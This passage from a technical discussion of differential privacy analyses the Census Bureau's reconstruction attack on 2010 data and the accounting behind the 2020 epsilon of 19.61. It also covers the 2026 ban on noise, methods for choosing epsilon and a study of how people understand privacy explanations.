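Records in the smallest blocks can be reconstructed by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. In a larger block, each published count is treated as an equation about the unknown records, such as "three women are aged 55 to 59". Software then searches for a list of people that satisfies all the equations, and for one block in Alabama with 16 residents, only one such list exists.

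The researchers also calculated how much two lists could differ if both fitted the same tables. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one list fits in 70% of inhabited blocks, which are home to 97 million people. An outsider can do this calculation from public tables and so identify which reconstructed blocks exactly match the Bureau's confidential swapped file. For the whole country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from that file. Compared with people's original answers, the reconstruction was correct for 91.9% of them using age bands and 46.6% using exact ages.

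### What the match rates prove

Reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to a second file that did, then read each matched person's race and ethnicity from the reconstruction. One version of the second file combined data that four companies were selling around 2010. The other took block, sex and age from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

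The table shows the share of matched people for whom the attacker got both race and ethnicity right. It also shows the results of two kinds of guess that use only the make-up of the block.

| Method | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, census-quality file | Most exposed people, census-quality file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
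| Guess in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Several critics had objected that the attack did no better than guessing, and the two columns for everyone support them. Most Americans have the same race and ethnicity as most people on their block. Abowd and colleagues cite Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents are White. Anyone can guess a resident's race there with high confidence, whether or not she answered the census, so the guess reveals nothing from her form.

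The last column covers people whose race or ethnicity differs from their block's most common answer, so guessing that answer fails. Their blocks have only one possible reconstruction, and nobody else on the block shares their sex and age band. If one of these people had not answered the census, the tables would have contained no trace of their answer about race or ethnicity. The attacker must therefore have learned it from the person's own record, which is the kind of loss differential privacy is meant to limit.

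The attack matched 2.4 million of the about 3.4 million people in this group and was correct for 2.3 million, although the paper's abstract claims 95% accuracy for the whole group. The researchers also used the true answers to decide who belonged to the group, which an outsider couldn't do. An outsider would see only that a reconstructed record differed from its neighbours, and would have to judge how far to trust it.

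Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so matches based on one of them prove little. Even if this is true, the 2010 method may not have protected people, because many of those reconstructions may differ only in details such as whether a woman is 31 or 33. The objection is stronger for blocks where the reconstructions differ widely. In the 5% of blocks with the most uncertainty, home to 53 million people, up to 42% of the reconstructed records could be wrong. But the objection doesn't apply to the 97 million people whose blocks have only one possible reconstruction.

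The researchers chose race and ethnicity as an illustration, though these may seem minor secrets and many neighbours know them anyway. They argue that other census tables could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child, an older person living alone or a household with more people than its lease allows, but they didn't carry out those attacks.

### Choosing a method for 2020

The researchers repeated the attack on the 2010 data with three other kinds of protection: swapping 5% of homes, swapping 50% of homes, and the differentially private system built for 2020. The table shows the results for the most exposed group, using the census-quality file.

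| Protection | People matched | Share of matches with the right race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 2.42 million | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 0.67 million | 21.8% |

Under the 2020 system, the attack was right about as often as a random guess weighted by how common each answer was in the block. Bureau officials had this comparison in October 2022, when they approved the final settings for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC), a detailed set of tables on age, race and households.

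The counts also had to be accurate enough to show where minority voters live, because states use them to redraw voting districts and have to comply with the Voting Rights Act. Abowd and colleagues concluded that the alternatives would either expose people or make the data too inaccurate for redistricting. Most of them work or used to work for the Bureau, so they were assessing their own employer's decision.

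According to Damien Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), the Bureau preferred differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack. The Bureau then chose the parameters to get as much accuracy as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to obtain a strong provable guarantee.

Much of the case for the 2020 settings therefore rests on an attack that failed, as does the case for the keyboard models that Google tested with canaries. The census attack was a demanding test in some ways, because the attackers had the true answers and a nearly perfect file of names. But they designed it for the 2010 tables. Against the 2020 system, it rebuilds the Bureau's noisy list of people and treats that list as accurate. An attacker who used the known distribution of the noise to judge which answers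 were most likely might do better.

### How two budgets became 19.61

The epsilon of 19.61 applies to the redistricting data, the first detailed results of the 2020 census. The Census Bureau's program adds whole-number Gaussian noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. It then adjusts the noisy counts so that, for example, the counties in a state add up to the state's total. The only additional confidential data used in the adjustment are a few totals that the Bureau publishes exactly, so the adjustment doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for the other counts.

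The Bureau kept its accounts in ρ, the parameter that Google also used for its keyboard models. Tables about people had a ρ of about 2.56 and tables about housing units had about 0.07, which makes 2.63 in total. To report an epsilon, the Bureau chose a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ and converted the two parts separately:

- people: ρ of 2.56 gives an epsilon of 17.14
- housing units: ρ of 0.07 gives an epsilon of 2.47
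- sum: 17.14 + 2.47 = 19.61.

Terada and colleagues reproduced these figures from the Bureau's documents and code. They point out that adding the ρ values before converting to epsilon gives only 17.44, because ρ adds up exactly, while adding converted epsilons overstates the total. One of the Bureau's own documents gives 17.44, but its press release gave 19.61, which is 2.17 higher for the same noise. Strictly, adding the two epsilons also doubles the delta, to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

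The guarantee uses the replace-one convention, so the attacker is trying to decide between two possible versions of Alice's answers. It doesn't cover the figures that the Bureau published without noise, such as each state's population and the number of homes in each block. An attacker who knew where everybody else lived could work out Alice's state from the state populations, whatever the value of epsilon.

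### Four answers at a false positive rate of 1%

The table below shows how many of the people who gave the suspected answer an attacker could identify, if the attacker accepts being wrong about 1% of the people who did not give it. The noise is the same in every row, but the result depends on how much of the guarantee the calculation uses.

| Basis of the calculation | Highest true positive rate |
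|---|---|
| The published pair, an epsilon of 19.61 and a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.9999997% |
| The best of many pairs converted from ρ | 99.7% |
| ρ itself | 69.8% |
| Gaussian noise with the same ρ | 48.7% |

The first two figures come from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which reported to the Census Bureau in 2022. JASON recognised that the published pair was a poor summary, so it searched other pairs with larger deltas for a better limit. This made little difference because the formula that converts ρ into pairs is loose. Terada and colleagues skipped the conversion, calculated the limit directly from the definition of ρ, and got 69.8%.

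Even that limit allows for algorithms that leak more than Gaussian noise does. For Gaussian noise, μ equals √(2ρ), so a ρ of 2.63 gives a μ of 2.29 and a limit of 48.7%. The 48.7% is approximate but probably very close. The Bureau used whole-number noise, and nobody has proved that the formula holds exactly for this combination of noisy counts. Kifer and colleagues, who also analysed the redistricting data in their 2022 paper, simulated the Bureau's noise a million times under each of two possible datasets and measured how well the best test could tell them apart. Their results agree with the approximation to two decimal places.

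Terada and colleagues convert each limit into the epsilon that would set the same limit with a delta of zero, so that the limits are easier to compare with those of other systems. They call this the "operationally equivalent" epsilon.

| False positive rate | Limit from ρ | Equivalent epsilon | Gaussian approximation | Equivalent epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
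| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

Terada and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge the census mainly by the size of 19.61. The table supports that conclusion but doesn't show that the guarantee is strong. An equivalent epsilon of 2.94 still allows an attacker to identify nearly 95% of the people they are looking for while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If an attacker thought there was a 10% chance that Alice gave a certain answer, a test with the figures in the top row could raise that estimate to 84% under the Gaussian approximation, or 89% under the limit from ρ.

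The equivalent epsilon also rises outside the range in the table, to about 5.4 at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 6.6 at 0.01% under the Gaussian approximation. On the scale that Dong and colleagues proposed, the redistricting data's μ of 2.29 lies between "borderline" and "basically non-private". The image classifier with an epsilon of 8 had a μ of 1.57, so its most exposed training example is better protected than the most exposed American in the redistricting data.

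### One attribute at a time

These limits apply when the two versions of Alice's record may differ in everything, including where she lives. Kifer and colleagues also considered what an attacker could learn about a single attribute. If the attacker already knows everything about Alice except whether she is Hispanic, the two versions differ only in that answer. Counts that ignore ethnicity, such as the number of adults on her block, are the same for both versions, so they don't help the attacker. The limit on what the attacker can learn therefore depends only on the part of the budget allocated to counts that involve ethnicity.

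If half of the total ρ went to those counts, for example, μ would fall from 2.29 to 1.62, and the highest true positive rate at 1% false positives would fall from 49% to 24%. The same reasoning applies to location. Somebody who knows Alice's county and wants to find her block learns nothing from the national, state or county counts, because those counts would be the same wherever in the county she lived.

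This is a better guide to ordinary risks than 19.61, because a neighbour or marketer usually wants to know one particular thing. It also doesn't assume that the attacker knows little, unlike several of the arguments in the previous section. However, the analyst has to name the secret in advance, and someone with several unusual characteristics could lose more privacy in total than any single attribute suggests.

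### Later releases with larger budgets

The redistricting data were only the first release. According to *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* by Su, Su and Wang (2026), the DHC has a ρ of 4.96. The Detailed DHC-A, which counts people in many detailed racial and ethnic groups and tribes, has a ρ of about 19.8, which converts to an epsilon of more than 60 at the same delta of 10⁻¹⁰. The table applies the Gaussian formula to all three releases.

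| Release | ρ | μ | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true positive rate at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistricting data | 2.63 | 2.29 | 49% | 7.7% |
| DHC | 4.96 | 3.15 | 80% | 28% |
| Detailed DHC-A | 19.8 | 6.29 | 99.996% | 99.5% |

The redistricting data is better protected than its published epsilon suggests, because the conversion to epsilon hid protection that μ shows, but the Detailed DHC-A has almost no protection even when measured by μ. An attacker who accepted only one false alarm in a million could still identify up to 94% of the people they were looking for. Real attackers would do worse because they know less than the proof assumes, but the proof doesn't show by how much.

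The reconstruction attack used the DHC settings and did little better than guessing, even though the proof for those settings allows an 80% success rate at 1% false positives. The attack's result can't be applied to the Detailed DHC-A, which has four times the ρ.

Better mathematics is unlikely to turn a weak guarantee into a strong one. Su and colleagues calculated the exact privacy loss of the DHC across eight geographic levels, with ten sets of questions at each level. They found that the Bureau could have kept its reported guarantee with 15% to 25% less noise variance, making the typical error about 8% to 13% smaller. This would have helped people who use the data, but it is a small correction compared with the difference between a weak guarantee and a strong one.

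John Abowd argued for moving from an infinite privacy loss to a bounded one first and lowering the bound later. In the census, the first step stopped the attack that had worked on the 2010 tables. But the budgets for the DHC and the Detailed DHC-A were larger than the first budget, and an attacker can combine the releases because they all draw on the same answers. Any reduction would have had to wait for the 2030 census, and the government has since banned the method.

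### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued an order called *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*. It forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. They should instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages into ranges. As a last resort, they may use suppression (withholding figures). The order bans differential privacy at any epsilon, and the Census Bureau understands it to cover swapping and synthetic data too.

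The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives accuracy as the official reason, explaining that noise led to concerns that the statistics had become less accurate and less trustworthy. Those concerns have a basis. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data, only 8% of the records in blocks with fewer than ten people still matched the true answers on all five characteristics, even with ages in bands, compared with 74% under the original swapping. The change that protects people in these tiny blocks also makes the data for any one of them nearly useless, although errors tend to cancel out in larger areas.

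Dwork and other researchers oppose the order in *An American privacy emergency* (2026). They argue that its motive is political and that the department skipped procedures required by law. They cite the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. The group had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. The researchers reply that the law requires the Bureau to hide this kind of information.

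They also argue that coarsening often fails to protect anybody. In their example, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing a single business, the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two businesses at a time. Suppose the totals are:

- 17 employees in the first town's two businesses
- 28 in the second town's two businesses
- 32 in the two breweries
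- 13 in the two bottling companies
- 20 in the two publicly owned businesses, which are the first town's brewery and the second town's bottling company.

The totals for the first town, the breweries and the publicly owned businesses add up to 69. This sum counts the first town's brewery three times and each of the other businesses once. Subtracting the county's 45 employees leaves 24, which is twice that brewery's staff, so it has 12 employees. Subtracting 12 from each of the three totals gives the staff of the other three businesses. Every published total covers at least two businesses, but together they reveal the number of employees at all four. The reconstruction of the 2010 census worked in the same way, with billions of equations.

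An agency can prevent this by publishing far fewer totals, so the practical question is how much detail the public will lose. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) expects less privacy, less usable data or both. Desfontaines agrees, and notes that the order leaves the legal duty of confidentiality in place. The Bureau accepts that coarsening and suppression can reduce what it publishes, especially about small areas and small groups. Exact tables have no finite epsilon, so the Bureau will again have to rely on testing to judge whether they are safe.

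The order took effect immediately, and the department did not invite public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). It applies only to new products, so the 2020 census data will not change. Outside researchers using confidential data in the government's secure centres may still add noise to their own results, and some job statistics will keep their noise until the Bureau renegotiates its agreements with the states that supply the data.

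The Bureau's leaders told a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August 2026 that they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). Officials there also conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo. Two days later, the Bureau announced that it no longer had a release date for the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested against the delay in a letter of 4 September. The Bureau expects to finish converting the survey by 2029, and plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census, protected without noise, in mid-2027.

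## Guidance for choosing epsilon, and what people understand of it

The Census Bureau looked for the most accurate data it could publish while defeating a known attack, and many companies chose an epsilon that made their product work. Several researchers propose instead that an organisation first decide how much an attacker may learn about one person, then calculate the epsilon that enforces this limit.

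### From a tolerated suspicion to an epsilon

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice is in a dataset of diabetes patients, and the hospital decides that its statistics must never raise this above 20%. A chance of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so the odds may grow by a factor of at most 19/4, or 4.75. When delta is zero, differential privacy caps this growth at e^ε. The hospital therefore needs an epsilon of at most ln 4.75, or about 1.6.

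Lee and Clifton derived a similar rule in 2011 for an attacker who knows that exactly one of n people is missing from a dataset. To keep the attacker's belief about who is missing below p,

ε ≤ (Δf/Δv) × ln((n − 1)p/(1 − p)).

Δf is the most one person can change the answer, and Δv is the largest difference between the answers from any two possible datasets. With 20 people, a limit of 20% and Δf equal to Δv, the formula also gives 1.6.

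The right epsilon depends on the question, because the ratio Δf/Δv differs from one question to another. In the example of the four students, epsilon for the average number of absences must be at most 0.38 to keep the attacker's belief below one third, but 2.8 is low enough for the median. Two of the four possible datasets have a median of 2 and the other two have a median of 3, so even the exact median would leave the attacker unsure between two students.

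The right epsilon also depends on people outside the dataset. Lee and Clifton imagine Purdue University publishing the average distance that the alumni on a secret shortlist have travelled from campus. Purdue's graduates include Apollo astronauts, who have been nearly 400,000 km away, and that distance changes the right epsilon even if no astronaut is on the list.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, consider an attacker who wants to learn one of Alice's answers. Under the add-or-remove convention, changing an answer means removing one record and adding another, so the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Epsilon therefore has to be half as large, or 0.78 for the same limits of 5% and 20%. Halving is more cautious than necessary for a single count, since changing Alice's answer from "no" to "yes"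 moves the count by only 1, as adding her record would.

| Suspicion before | Highest tolerated suspicion after | Epsilon to hide whether Alice is in the data | Epsilon to hide one of her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The method gives a large epsilon only when the attacker starts with almost no suspicion. If the hospital chose an epsilon of 9.9 on that assumption but an attacker started out 5% sure, the attacker could end up 99.9% sure.

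Since an agency can't know what attackers already believe, Pathiraja and Reiter ask it to limit how much the results can change each possible starting belief. Their example is a study of 1,095 people, about half of whom have Crohn's disease, a bowel disease that affects about 1 in 800 people. An attacker who finds out that Alice took part can raise their estimate of her chance of having the disease from 0.125% to 50% before seeing any results. The agency in the example lets the results multiply this attacker's odds by 5, which gives an epsilon of 0.80. For an attacker who sees no connection between taking part and having the disease, it allows only a doubling, which gives 0.35. To satisfy every limit, the agency has to use the smallest epsilon, in this case 0.35.

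These proofs require delta to be zero. Pathiraja and Reiter also assume that the attacker can learn nothing about anyone else's record from Alice's, which may be false in a small dataset or for members of one family. The tolerated suspicion of 20% is a judgement and cannot be proved.

### Calibrating noise to an attack's success

The odds method doesn't apply directly to Gaussian noise, which has no finite epsilon when delta is zero. For model training, a team can instead use the attack-aware calibration that Kulynych and colleagues proposed in 2024, which sets the noise based on the attack success rate the team is willing to tolerate.

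Suppose the team decides that an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of non-members may identify at most 20% of members. The formula for Gaussian differential privacy then gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(0.20) − Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −0.84 + 1.64 = 0.80.

For a single release, the noise must have a standard deviation of 1.25 (1/0.80) times the most one person can change the result. For a training run, an accounting program searches for the noise level that keeps the whole run within the same limit.

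A team that chose epsilon first would add much more noise. It would solve 20% = e^ε × 5% to get an epsilon of 1.4, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Calibrating the noise directly gives the same promised limit on the attack, but the published epsilon would be 3.4 at the same delta.

The odds method applies the 20% limit to the attacker's belief after every possible output, whereas calibration applies it to the attack's average success rate. With the calibrated noise, about one in a hundred releases that include Alice would raise an attacker's suspicion that she is present from 5% to 32% or more. If a single exposure would be very harmful, a team should also check the limit at much lower false positive rates.

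### Published ranges and their grounds

Many engineers want a recommended range for epsilon, and two widely available sources give one. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a Google guide to private machine learning, sorts epsilons into three tiers. *Differential Privacy: Future Work & Open Challenges*, a blog post by Joseph Near and David Darais for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives different ranges.

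| Epsilon | Google's guide | NIST blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Strong | Strong |
| 1 to 5 | Reasonable | Strong |
| 5 to 10 | Reasonable | Robust in a variety of settings |
| 10 to 20 | Weak to none | Robust in a variety of settings |
| Above 20 | Weak to none | Possibly meaningful |

Google's guide and the blog post disagree most about values between 10 and 20, partly because they assess different things. The guide grades the formal guarantee, while the post relies on "current experience", including that nobody was known to have successfully attacked the large deployed systems. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence when few outsiders can study a system's outputs. The post also reports a "broad consensus" that values below 5 are strong, which seems inconsistent with the early literature's list of values up to ln 3. At epsilon 5, the definition allows an attacker's suspicion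 about a person to rise from 10% to 94%.

Only the guide's first tier follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an epsilon of up to 10 as a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal" and call values around 10 a "sweet spot" because complex models remain acceptably accurate there. They concede that the guarantee might seem dubious at that level. Accuracy explains why companies want an epsilon of 10, but it isn't evidence that 10 protects anybody. Several members of the team had worked on Gboard's private models, the first of which has an epsilon of 8.9 by the guide's calculation, so they were partly describing their own practice.

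The guide also cites experiments, including one in which training large language models at an epsilon of 320 made attempts to extract training data 15 times less successful. The guide's remaining ground is the hope that better mathematics would show the true guarantees to be stronger. Audits since then suggest this is unlikely for attackers who see every training step, though it remains possible for some who see only the finished model.

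The guide says that a guarantee with an epsilon above 10 isn't enough on its own to show that the data are anonymous. It suggests auditing the model, testing it against attacks or removing sensitive data before training. Even so, it recommends training with differential privacy at any finite epsilon, because developers can then measure whether the next version is more private.

The tiers apply only when epsilon covers everything one user contributed, so VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 per sequence of text doesn't place it in the "reasonable" tier for somebody who wrote many sequences. The guide also repeats a 2022 warning from Choquette-Choo and colleagues that many papers calculate epsilon as if each example entered each batch independently at random, when the program actually shuffled the data and cut it into fixed-size batches. The guide asks developers to report such mismatches and to say whether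 epsilon covers the trial runs used to choose the training settings.

In March 2025, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the final version of a draft from December 2023. The guidelines are meant to help organisations judge claims about privacy software. NIST's example is a vendor who promises that its product will make it impossible to re-identify anybody. Differential privacy can't support that promise at any useful epsilon.

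### What 963 people understood

Even a well-chosen epsilon means little to the people whose data it protects unless somebody explains it. Nanayakkara and colleagues tested three explanations on 963 US adults. Participants imagined that their employer had asked whether they felt supported by their manager, and that they wanted to answer "no". The manager, who might retaliate, knew that everybody else on the team would answer "yes". The company would add Laplace noise to the number of "no" answers before reporting it.

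The first explanation gave the odds in words: at epsilon 0.5, 39 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe that the participant had answered "no" if they stayed out of the survey, and 61 would if they took part. The second added a grid of icons to these numbers. The third showed five noisy counts that the manager might see in each case, some fractional or negative.

The table gives the odds for the four epsilons in the study. The last row extends the same calculation to 10.

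| Epsilon | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if you stay out | Reports out of 100 that suggest "no" if you take part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | More than 99 |

At epsilon 10, the explanation would be nearly the same as the one the researchers gave a comparison group with no privacy protection. A company using this format would therefore find it hard to present such a value as protective, at least when the result is a single count and the manager knows everyone else's answer.

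Two true-or-false questions tested whether people understood the risk. Compared with people who saw sample counts, those who read the odds in words had 4.7 times the odds of a higher score, and those who also saw icons had 7.6 times the odds. This comparison somewhat favours the odds formats, because one question asked whether the manager was more than twice as likely to suspect a "no", and those formats showed people both numbers.

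People who saw the odds were more likely to feel they had enough information to decide than people who read a standard description that doesn't mention epsilon. But they were no more confident in their understanding of the protection or in their decision.

The odds that people agreed to share their data were about twice as high with either odds format as with the standard description, and nearly four times as high with the sample counts. People shown the sample counts understood the risk least but were the most willing to share, so a company that judged explanations by how many people agreed would choose the worst one.

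People were less willing to share when they were told epsilon was higher. Each increase of 1 in epsilon reduced the odds of sharing by 19%, so raising it from 0.1 to 4 would cut those odds by more than half. Some participants reasoned from the numbers. One wrote that taking part made the manager only slightly more likely to suspect a "no", "so I may as well give my opinion". Others would have answered honestly whatever the risk.

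### Consent and practice

The survey assigned explanations at random, so it is good evidence that the wording changes what people understand and say they would do. It is weaker evidence about real consent, because the participants risked nothing, were younger and better educated than the US population, and were excluded if they twice failed a simple question about the scenario. People who click through a phone's privacy notice probably understand less. In a compulsory census, a clear explanation can inform people, but they have to take part whether or not they consent.

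Khavkin and Toch compared published configurations. These show which values organisations disclose and what reasons they give, but not whether those were the real reasons or whether users knew about them. Khavkin and Toch found no system that took users' privacy preferences into account. They suggest that Apple could in principle let people choose their own epsilon, since each device adds its own noise.

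They also found that epsilons had tended to rise over the previous five years among both companies and public bodies. They based this finding on a small number of very different systems and say that measuring the trend accurately will require more deployments.

### The epsilon register

The public register that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2019 now exists in an early form. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the privacy start-up Oblivious began a prototype in spring 2024. Oblivious then developed the register with OpenDP, a Harvard-led open-source software project that hosts it. Each system has a "deployment card" that describes its settings, with explanations for readers who don't know the mathematics. In December 2025 the register had just over 30 entries, fewer than the 42 deployments that Khavkin and Toch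 examined.

Altman and colleagues propose that NIST take over as host, with a public working group to maintain the quality of the entries. NIST accepted public comments on the plan until 5 December 2025, and it was still a draft at the end of the year.

Altman and colleagues hope that comparison with other systems will encourage organisations to strengthen their protections, but it could also have the opposite effect. They note that engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks, as Israel's Ministry of Health did. A team that copies a typical value from the register may be using one that somebody else chose for accuracy, with different data and a different privacy unit.
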